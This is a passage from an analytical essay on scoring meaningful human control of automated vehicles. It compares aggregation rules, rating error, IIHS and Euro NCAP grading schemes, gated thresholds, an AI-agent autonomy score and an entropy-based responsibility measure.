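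The shortfall shrinks when the true scores are far apart, because the rater is then unlikely to get their order wrong. If they differ by 2*σ*, it is only 0.05*σ*. Rating error can therefore bias the minimum rule against balanced systems. Suppose that *σ* is one point, one car has true scores of 3 and 3, and another has 2.7 and 4.7. The minimum rule should rank the first car higher. With rating error, however, the first car's minimum averages 2.44 and the second car's averages 2.65, so raters will tend to put the second car first.

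The cascade complicates this by taking the highest score among people before it takes the lowest among aspects. Taking the highest tends to select scores that raters set too high. If everybody has the same true score on all four aspects and the errors are independent, the final score is too low by 1.03*σ* on average when the rater scores one person and by about 0.27*σ* with two people, but too high by about 0.09*σ* with three. The two biases nearly cancel with two or three people, but the rater decides how many people to include. The method that compares each person's own scores first has the same problem, since it also takes a highest and a lowest score.

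Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because a single rater who likes a car may score it too high on everything. If the errors on any two indicators have a correlation of 0.5, the mean of four has a standard deviation of 0.79*σ* instead of 0.50*σ*, and adding indicators cannot bring it below 0.71*σ*. The minimum's average shortfall becomes smaller, about 0.73*σ* for four indicators, because the errors rise and fall together. But the whole score may be wrong in a way that nobody can see from the ratings. Having different people rate different aspects would help make the errors independent.

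Adding raters helps both rules if the evaluator averages across raters before combining aspects. Averaging five independent raters' scores on each aspect cuts the error to 0.45*σ*, so the minimum of the four aspect scores is too low by only 0.46*σ*. If each rater instead takes the minimum and the evaluator averages the results, the shortfall stays at 1.03*σ* however many raters there are. V-Dem, a research project that rates how democratic countries are, similarly combines its experts' ratings for each indicator before it combines indicators into indices.

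### Error, readings of the scale, and values

These calculations assume that each aspect has a true score and that raters' errors are random. Raters can also disagree because they use the scale differently, as when a 3 means "adequate" to one person and "middling" to another. Or they may agree on what the car did and what a 3 means but hold different values, and so disagree about whose reasons the car should have followed.

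An evaluator can often tell from the pattern of the ratings whether raters differ because of error, different readings of the scale, or different values. If a rater gives the same car a 2 in March and a 4 in May with no new information, she is making errors. If one rater scores every car about a point higher than another, they probably read the scale differently. If two raters agree on most cars but differ whenever the driver's interests conflict with a cyclist's, they may disagree about values, and the evaluator should ask for their reasons. Khastgir and colleagues could have learned something about error by comparing rounds 2 and 3, when the groups had the same members. They found no change in the exposure ratings, which had no rules in either round, but the experts may have remembered their earlier ratings.

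*Error* is the easiest to reduce. Better evidence helps, because raters who watch a driver respond to a simulated failure have to guess less than raters who only know that she owns the car. Splitting a large judgement into smaller ones also helps. *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security* cites research that found people agree more about a security threat when they rate its probability and severity separately than when they rate its overall risk. This supports rating a driver's understanding of the car separately from her understanding of responsibility, although experts in Khastgir and colleagues' workshop who rated separate parts still disagreed about each one.

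Khastgir and colleagues cite a study of raters using a framework for classifying human errors in accidents. Training made the raters more consistent, but significant differences remained, both between raters and between the same rater's judgements at different times.

*Different readings of the scale* call for anchored descriptions, which state what somebody must know or do to earn each score. For understanding of the system, a 2 might mean that the driver knows some situations in which she has to take over, and a 4 that she can name every such situation in the manual and has practised taking over in a simulator. Without these descriptions, two raters may mean different things by a 2.

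Raters can disagree even about precisely worded classes if they lack the facts to apply them. ISO 26262, for example, defines controllability with numbers. In the easiest class above zero, at least 99 per cent of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm, in the next at least 90 per cent can, and in the hardest fewer than 90 per cent can. Two experts may both understand these definitions and still choose different classes, because neither knows how many people would get out of the way of a pod. For the cascade, an anchor that mentions what a driver can do in a simulator is useful only if someone has tested her in one.

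Statistical models can correct for some differences between raters after the ratings are in. V-Dem, which draws on more than 4,200 country experts, has the most developed example (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues 2026). About five experts independently rate each country in each year, and *The V–Dem Measurement Model* attributes their disagreements to differences of opinion or to mistakes. Marquardt and Pemstein (2018) argue that the plain average, which remains standard practice, may be inaccurate because experts vary in how much they know and how they interpret the scale.

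V-Dem uses an item response theory model, which assumes that each expert's impression of a country equals its true value plus some error. The expert then turns the impression into a score using private cut-off points. From all the ratings, the model estimates the true values, each expert's cut-offs and how large each expert's errors tend to be. If rater B's cut-offs are consistently lower than rater A's, the model treats B's 4 as equivalent to A's 3. It also gives an uncertainty interval for each estimate. According to V-Dem's *Methodology* page, when the intervals around two estimates don't overlap, readers can be confident that the difference isn't due to measurement error. But two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is real.

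Such a model needs a lot of data. It can distinguish a strict rater from a bad car only if several raters score the same cars, and one or two scores give little information about a rater. A panel of five that rates a single car provides too little data, but a panel that rates thirty cars on every aspect might provide enough. Even then, the model would only put A and B on a common scale, and the threshold for enough control would be as uncertain as before.

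None of these remedies resolves disagreement that comes from *different values*. Suppose four engineers and a cyclists' representative rate how well a car tracks human reasons, and the car regularly passes cyclists with only the legal minimum of space. The engineers give it a 4 because it obeys the law and gets its driver home. The cyclists' representative gives it a 1 because it frightens people. A measurement model gives less weight to raters whose scores differ from the rest, so it would treat her as unreliable and move the estimate towards the engineers' score. If she is right that a cyclist's fear is a relevant reason, the model has discounted the most informative rating on the panel.

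Anchored descriptions can remove this disagreement in another way. If a 4 is described as "obeys all traffic rules", the representative has to give a 4 too, and agreement rises because whoever wrote the scale has settled the dispute for her. That may be legitimate if a regulator has the authority to decide whose reasons count and publishes the decision. It is much less legitimate if the carmaker wrote the scale. Khastgir and colleagues point out that carmakers already have a reason to prefer lower safety levels, since higher ones make development more expensive.

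An evaluator can keep a dispute about values visible by asking each rater to write down whose reasons she counted. All five raters can then score the car twice, once counting the cyclists' fear as a relevant reason and once leaving it out. If they agree closely within each round, their earlier disagreement was about values, and the difference between the two results shows how much that choice affects the score. If they still disagree within a round, better evidence, clearer descriptions or training might help.

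## Should the result be reported as one score or as a profile?

A rater who has given a car 5 for tracking and 2 for tracing can publish both numbers or use a rule to combine them into one. Two organisations that test partly automated cars publish both kinds of result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, gives each system an overall grade (good, acceptable, marginal or poor) in *Partial automation safeguards*, along with a grade in each of seven categories, such as driver monitoring and emergency procedures. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, publishes an overall grade and the scores behind it. Neither organisation claims to measure meaningful human control, but both assess whether the driver stays able and ready to control the car.

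### The case for one score

Single scores are easy to compare. IIHS has graded 14 systems in seven categories, so a buyer using all the grades would have to weigh 98 of them. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) summarized the overall grades as one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. But a buyer who relies on the overall grade accepts IIHS's view of how the categories trade off, probably without knowing what it is. This matters little for a system that does badly in almost every category, but a lot for one with mixed grades.

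A regulator who must approve or reject a car needs a yes or a no. If she receives only a profile, she has to combine the scores herself, and she might excuse weak tracing in one car and later reject another car for it. A published rule would treat both cars alike. It could combine the scores into a total, or it could require a minimum score for tracking and another for tracing. Different decisions may also need different rules. An insurer setting a premium and an investigator trying to establish who is responsible for a crash could start from the same profile, but a total designed for the insurer could mislead the investigator.

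A single number is also convenient for monitoring a system over time. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, propose an autonomy score that companies can use to set limits for their AI agents and notice when an agent drifts past them. It combines two rates. The initiative rate is the share of tasks that the agent generated itself, and the consultation rate is the share on which it asked somebody for information or approval:

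autonomy score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

Each company chooses its own weights, which add up to 1. The score leaves out collaboration, where a person and an agent work on a task together.

Suppose both weights are 0.5, and an agent generates 10 per cent of its tasks and consults somebody on 10 per cent. Its score is 0.5. After an update, both rates rise to 90 per cent, and the score is still 0.5. The agent used to mostly follow orders without asking questions, and now it generates most of its own tasks and asks about nearly all of them. A supervisor who plotted the two rates separately would notice the change.

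The consultation rate is also weak because it counts requests, not what people do with them. Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in a simulated supply chain, where a function that approved every request stood in for the user. Asking more often therefore lowered an agent's autonomy score without giving anyone more control.

Totals can also be compared over time only while the formula stays the same. According to The Brake Report's *Euro NCAP unveils major 2026 safety testing protocols*, Euro NCAP will update its protocols every three years. IIHS's ratings page now lists a requirement that drivers be unable to use the automation above 80 mph, but the 2024 IIHS rating rules have no test for this. When a formula changes, a reader with the separate scores can still follow the dimensions that stayed the same.

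The best argument for one score is that it makes it harder for carmakers to advertise only their best dimension. Of the 14 systems IIHS graded, 13 have a good grade in at least one category, including ten of the 11 graded poor overall. Rating error also helps carmakers, because a car's highest score is often one that raters set too high.

With one score, carmakers can't choose which dimension to quote, but they have more reason to lobby over the weights. With a profile, a testing body could address selective quotation by requiring anyone who quotes one of its scores to quote the lowest as well.

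### The case for a profile

A profile shows where a system fails. General Motors' Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link are both rated marginal overall. Super Cruise has good grades for attention reminders, emergency procedures and safety features, but poor grades for driver monitoring, lane changes and cooperative steering (whether the car keeps helping while the driver steers). ProPILOT with Navi-link has no poor grades, and its weakest areas are driver monitoring and emergency procedures, both marginal. The two systems need different improvements, which the overall grade doesn't show.

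A profile can also show whether somebody has already solved a problem. In PropertyCasualty360's *Most partial automation driving systems lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey said that no system did well across the board but at least one performed well in each category, so the fixes were readily available. The grades mostly support him, but no system got a good grade for driver monitoring, where the best were two Ford systems graded acceptable.

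Evaluators can publish both a single score and a profile, as IIHS does, but a defender of single scores who makes this argument concedes that the score can't replace the profile.

A profile also leaves out contested weights, such as how much a cyclist's safety counts against a driver's time. Some weighting remains, though. IIHS's grade for driver monitoring, for example, already combines the results of up to eight tests, and readers may weight all the dimensions equally without thinking about it.

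These objections show that no profile is neutral, but a profile is still not equivalent to a total. Deciding how many failed camera tests make a system marginal is a narrower judgement than deciding how much tracing to give up for better tracking. A reader who would weigh tracing and tracking differently can still use the separate scores.

Finally, a profile can show how uncertain each dimension is. Suppose engineers have tested a car on hundreds of drives and given it 4 for tracking, with a standard error of 0.2. A single rater has interviewed one engineer and given the car 2 for tracing, with a standard error of 1. The average is 3, with a standard error of about 0.5. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the tracing score, but a reader who saw only the average and its standard error couldn't tell. A second interview would reduce the uncertainty much more than another hundred drives.

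The drawback of a profile is that several uncertain scores are harder to interpret together. Lonkar warns that separate 95 per cent bounds on several error rates don't give 95 per cent confidence that all of them hold. With ten independent bounds, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60 per cent. An evaluator could compensate by requiring 99.5 per cent confidence for each, but she would then need about 5,300 error-free cases instead of 2,995 to show that an error rate is below one in a thousand.

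### Ranking systems without weights

An evaluator doesn't always need weights to rank two systems. One system dominates another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. It then has the higher weighted average under any weights, as long as every dimension has positive weight.

Euro NCAP's 2025 results are an example. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving gradings* describes two scores. *Assistance Competence* covers how well a system supports the driver without encouraging misuse or overreliance. *Safety Backup* covers how the car protects people when something goes wrong, such as when the driver doesn't respond. The table's figures come from The Brake Report's *Car Assisted Driving Safety Assessed* for the Renault and the Tesla, and from CarsGuide's *Misleading Tesla Autopilot slammed by European safety authority* for the Volvo.

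| Car | Assistance Competence | Safety Backup | Sum | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renault 5 | 73% | 92% | 165 | Very Good |
| Volvo EX30 | 62% | 72% | 134 | Moderate |
| Tesla Model S | 30% | 94% | 124 | Moderate |

The Renault dominates the Volvo because it is ahead on both scores. Ranking the Tesla against either requires weights, because it has the highest score for Safety Backup and by far the lowest for Assistance Competence.

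If Assistance Competence has weight *w* and Safety Backup has weight 1 − *w*, the Renault has a higher total than the Tesla whenever *w* is above 0.04. Hardly anybody would choose a lower weight, so this comparison is almost as safe as dominance. The Volvo has a higher total than the Tesla only if *w* is above 0.41. People could reasonably choose a weight on either side of that figure, so their order is a matter of judgement. The grade "Moderate" shows neither this judgement nor the difference between the cars.

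Dominance does not depend on the size of a lead. The Renault does not dominate the Tesla because the Tesla is two points ahead on Safety Backup, even though the Renault is 43 points ahead on Assistance Competence. If an evaluator treated differences smaller than the rating error as ties, the Renault might dominate the Tesla too.

Among the 14 systems that IIHS graded, one system dominates the other in 28 of the 91 pairs. Lexus Teammate, the only system with an acceptable overall grade, dominates Genesis's Highway Driving Assist 2, which is worse in five categories and better in none. But Teammate doesn't dominate Genesis's simpler system, even though that system has poor grades in four categories. The simpler system has a good grade for how its cruise control resumes after a stop, and Teammate has only an acceptable one. IIHS also gives a good grade in this category to any system that can't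 resume by itself, so lacking a feature can keep a system from being dominated.

Dominance becomes rarer as the number of dimensions grows. If two systems' scores were unrelated and never tied, one system would dominate the other half the time with two dimensions, but only one time in 64 with seven. IIHS's figure of 28 in 91 is much higher, partly because most of the systems have the same grades for lane changes and cooperative steering. An evaluator who wants to rank systems without weights therefore has a reason to keep the profile short, since scores for tracking and tracing alone would rank more pairs than scores for ten aspects of each.

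For the other 63 pairs, an evaluator can report that the ranking depends on what the reader values. A league table would be more convenient, but someone would have to choose weights to put those pairs in order.

### How Euro NCAP limits credit for assistance

Under Euro NCAP's current rules, the *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), a car can earn up to 100 points for Vehicle Assistance, which covers speed control, adaptive cruise control and steering, and up to 100 for Driver Engagement. Its Assistance Competence score is the lower of the two. A car with 90 for assistance and 60 for engagement gets 60, and improving its steering would not raise that score unless its driver engagement also improved.

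This is the minimum rule, but Euro NCAP bases it on a "balance principle" rather than on the argument that tracking and tracing are both necessary. Under this principle, the more a car assists, the more it must keep the driver engaged. The Tesla interviews described earlier support this, since drivers who trusted the car paid less attention.

The cap may not go far enough, though, because it removes the credit for extra assistance without penalising the extra risk. A car with 90 for assistance and 30 for engagement gets the same Assistance Competence as a car with 30 for both. By the balance principle, the car with stronger assistance should score lower, because its driver has more reason to stop paying attention.

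Driver Engagement has four parts worth 25 points each:

- *Consumer information* covers the system's name, its marketing, a quick start guide and the handbook.
- *System status* covers whether the driver can see what the system is doing.
- *Driver monitoring* covers how the car detects hands off the wheel, distraction and phone use.
- *Driving collaboration* covers how easily the driver can override the steering and how the system responds.

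The parts of Euro NCAP's assessment roughly match the Delft group's concerns about what drivers understand and what they can do, but Euro NCAP examines what carmakers provide, not what drivers have learned. For example, a system whose name includes a word like "assist" earns 10 points, a neutral name earns 5, and a name that suggests automation, such as one with "auto" or "pilot", earns none. A driver could still misunderstand a system with a modest name.

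Euro NCAP adds together the parts of its Driver Engagement score, so strength on one can make up for weakness on another. Euro NCAP (2025) gave the Porsche Macan 85 points out of 100. The car scored 25 points each for consumer information, system status and driving collaboration, but only 10 for driver monitoring.

The overall grade then depends on the sum of the Assistance Competence and Safety Backup scores. A car needs 160 of the 200 points for "Very Good", 140 for "Good", 120 for "Moderate" and 100 for "Entry". Neither score has its own minimum in this calculation, so a car with full marks for Safety Backup would need only 20 points for Assistance Competence to be "Moderate". Euro NCAP graded the Tesla Model S before the 2026 protocol took effect, but its 124 points would fall in the same band today.

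A combined score is defensible as a measure of safety, because a car that protects people when the driver fails is safer than one that doesn't. It would be a poor measure of human control, because Safety Backup mostly concerns what the machine does after the driver has stopped controlling it. A 94 there doesn't make up for a 30 on Assistance Competence, which is the more useful number for judging the driver's control.

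Since 2026, Euro NCAP has also linked these results to its star rating. A car that offers assisted driving must score at least 50 per cent each for driver monitoring and driving collaboration to get any points in the driver monitoring section of the star rating. The star rating also has a minimum for each of four stages of safety, according to The Brake Report.

### How IIHS adds up demerits

IIHS uses a sum with very uneven weights. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) gives no demerits for a good grade and the following for the others:

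| Category | Poor | Marginal | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety features | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Driver monitoring, attention reminders and emergency procedures (each) | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Cooperative steering | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Cruise control resuming | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Automated lane change | 5 | – | – |

A system is rated good overall with up to 9 demerits, acceptable with up to 29, marginal with up to 49 and poor with 50 or more. When testers run a test three times, the worst run counts. A system is automatically rated poor if it doesn't monitor the driver or never alerts her.

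The table shows how far apart the grades are. For driver monitoring, the step from good to acceptable adds 5 demerits, the next adds 10 and the last adds 15. Somebody chose these numbers, and readers can object to them. A plain average is less open because it implicitly treats the steps as equal.

A weight can also be large enough to work as a gate. A poor grade for safety features adds 50 demerits, which is enough to make a system poor overall however well it does elsewhere. Eight of the 11 poor systems have that grade. A poor grade for lane changes adds only 5, so a system that changes lanes without asking the driver could still be good overall. Yet IIHS's ratings page lists driver-initiated or driver-confirmed lane changes among the requirements for a good rating.

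Applying the table to the published grades gives Lexus Teammate 21 demerits, ProPILOT with Navi-link 45 and Super Cruise 46. Nissan's other system, ProPILOT Assist 2.0, has 50, one more than the limit for marginal. If a poor grade for lane changes added 10 demerits instead of 5, Super Cruise would have 51 and would also be rated poor. Super Cruise and ProPILOT 2.0 are only four demerits apart, and each has a better grade than the other in at least one category, but a reader who sees only "marginal" and "poor" might think there was a clear gap between them.

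Super Cruise also shows how narrow the automatic rule is. It is graded poor for driver monitoring but marginal overall, because it has no demerits for attention reminders, emergency procedures or safety features. Evaluators who consider driver monitoring necessary would want a stricter rule. IIHS reports that the magazine Consumer Reports planned to award points for partial automation only to systems with adequate driver monitoring.

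### Gates first, then a total

Some recent designs use both gates and a total, but a good total cannot make up for a failed gate. In *When Not to Automate*, a protocol for deciding which jobs a company should automate, a job must first promise a net benefit of at least 15 per cent and then score below 0.70 on each of four risks. A job that passes these gates must also have a weighted average below 0.60.

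The average identifies jobs with several moderate risks. A job that scores 0.65 on every risk passes each gate, but its average of 0.65 is too high, so the protocol recommends that a person supervise the AI instead of letting it do the job alone. If the cut-off for the average were also 0.70, the average could never reject a job that had passed the gates, because an average can't be higher than the highest score in it.

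The gates are also more informative than the average when a job fails. A job that fails on lost expertise or reduced resilience stays with a person. A job that fails on regulation goes to an AI under human supervision, and one that fails on public trust stays with a person whom the AI assists. When a job fails on the average, the recommendation is always human supervision, whichever risks caused the failure.

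Results near the cut-off depend on the weights. Suppose a job scores 0.69 on two risks and 0.50 on the other two. If the high scores are for lost expertise and regulation, which have the largest weights, the weighted average is 0.61 and the job needs supervision. If they are for resilience and public trust, the weighted average is 0.58 and the AI can do the job alone. The researchers acknowledge that decisions based on the average are sensitive to the weights. They set the cut-off using only four worked examples.

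For human control, an evaluator could require a score of at least 2 on both tracking and tracing, and an average of at least 3. A car that scores 5 and 1 would fail the minimum, a car that scores 2 and 2 would fail the average, and cars that score 3 and 3 or 4 and 2 would pass.

The reason for adding the average would be different, though. Several moderate risks can add up to a large expected loss for a company, but tracking and tracing don't add up in that way. If a score of 2 is enough on each, a car that scores 2 on both is under meaningful human control, and the average wouldn't reveal any further problem.

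The average would make more sense as a margin for rating error. If a car scores exactly at both gates, and errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, there is roughly a three in four chance that at least one of its true scores is below its gate. Raising both gates would also provide a margin, but it would reject a car that scores 4 and 2.

In his scorecard for systems that read financial documents, Lonkar defines quality as a list of ten separate measures and recommends reporting weighted and geometric averages "only as secondary summaries." In his invented example, system A has the higher total but isn't eligible for automatic processing, because the upper bound on how often it confuses money coming in with money going out exceeds the limit. System B has a lower total but passes every gate and moves on to the next stage.

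Failing a gate doesn't make system A useless. Lonkar describes four levels of use: research only, use where a person checks the critical fields, automation of a few low-risk fields, and full automation within a defined scope. Regulators could treat cars similarly. A car with good tracking but weak tracing might be acceptable on a test route with a trained supervisor, even if it is not ready for sale. However, the scorecard is a proposal, and Lonkar reports no results from using it.

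Of these designs, Lonkar's arrangement suits human control best. It keeps the separate scores and uses gates for yes-or-no decisions. It also allows a total for ranking the systems that pass, if somebody needs one and publishes the weights. Trumpler and colleagues' autonomy score could fit too, if companies reported the initiative and consultation rates beside the total.

### One quantity instead of several

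Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer's responsibility quantification model avoids the problem of combining scores, because it defines a single quantity from the start. It measures how much of the uncertainty about an outcome remains once we know what the automation contributed. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, written *H*. For an event with two possible outcomes, it is 0 when one of them is certain and 1 bit when both are equally likely. The formula is:

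human responsibility = H(outcome, given the automation's contribution) / H(outcome)

Suppose a car recommends braking in half of all cases and the driver decides whether to brake. If she always follows the recommendation, it fully predicts the outcome, so her responsibility is 0. If her decisions are independent of the recommendation, her responsibility is 1. If she departs from it one time in ten, whether or not it is to brake, her responsibility is about 0.47.

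Douer and Meyer's model needs no weights, because it measures everything in bits. It also exposes cases where people have a role on paper but make no difference. When they applied it to autonomous weapons, they found that people's share of responsibility is often low even when they perform major functions. They acknowledge that the model assumes stable conditions and full knowledge of how the person and the automation behave, and ignores timing.

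The formula leaves out *tracking* because it doesn't consider reasons. A driver who overrides the car at random one time in ten gets the same 0.47 as a driver who overrides it only when it is wrong. If a car responded so well to the relevant reasons that its driver never had to override it, the formula would put her responsibility at 0, though she could still be in control under the Delft theory. The formula also averages over all cases, so rare interventions count for little. A driver who overrides the car once in a thousand cases gets about 0.01, even if she prevents a death each time.

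The responsibility formula leaves out *tracing* because it doesn't consider what anybody understands. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, and never misses, gets 0, which seems right. If the light comes on half the time and he sleeps through one light in ten, his responsibility rises to about 0.24 because his lapses now affect the outcome. That is reasonable for causal responsibility, but he has less control than before. Engineers don't appear in the calculation if it treats everything the machine does as the automation's contribution. An engineer who knows that her shuttle detects cyclists poorly at dusk would get no score, although the Delft theory traces the shuttle's behaviour to her.

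Douer and Meyer's measure could still be useful as one entry in a profile, showing how much an operator's decisions affect what happens. If the value is low, an evaluator would have reason to suspect that the operator is there only to take the blame. The evaluator would need to check a high value against what the operator knows and why she intervenes.
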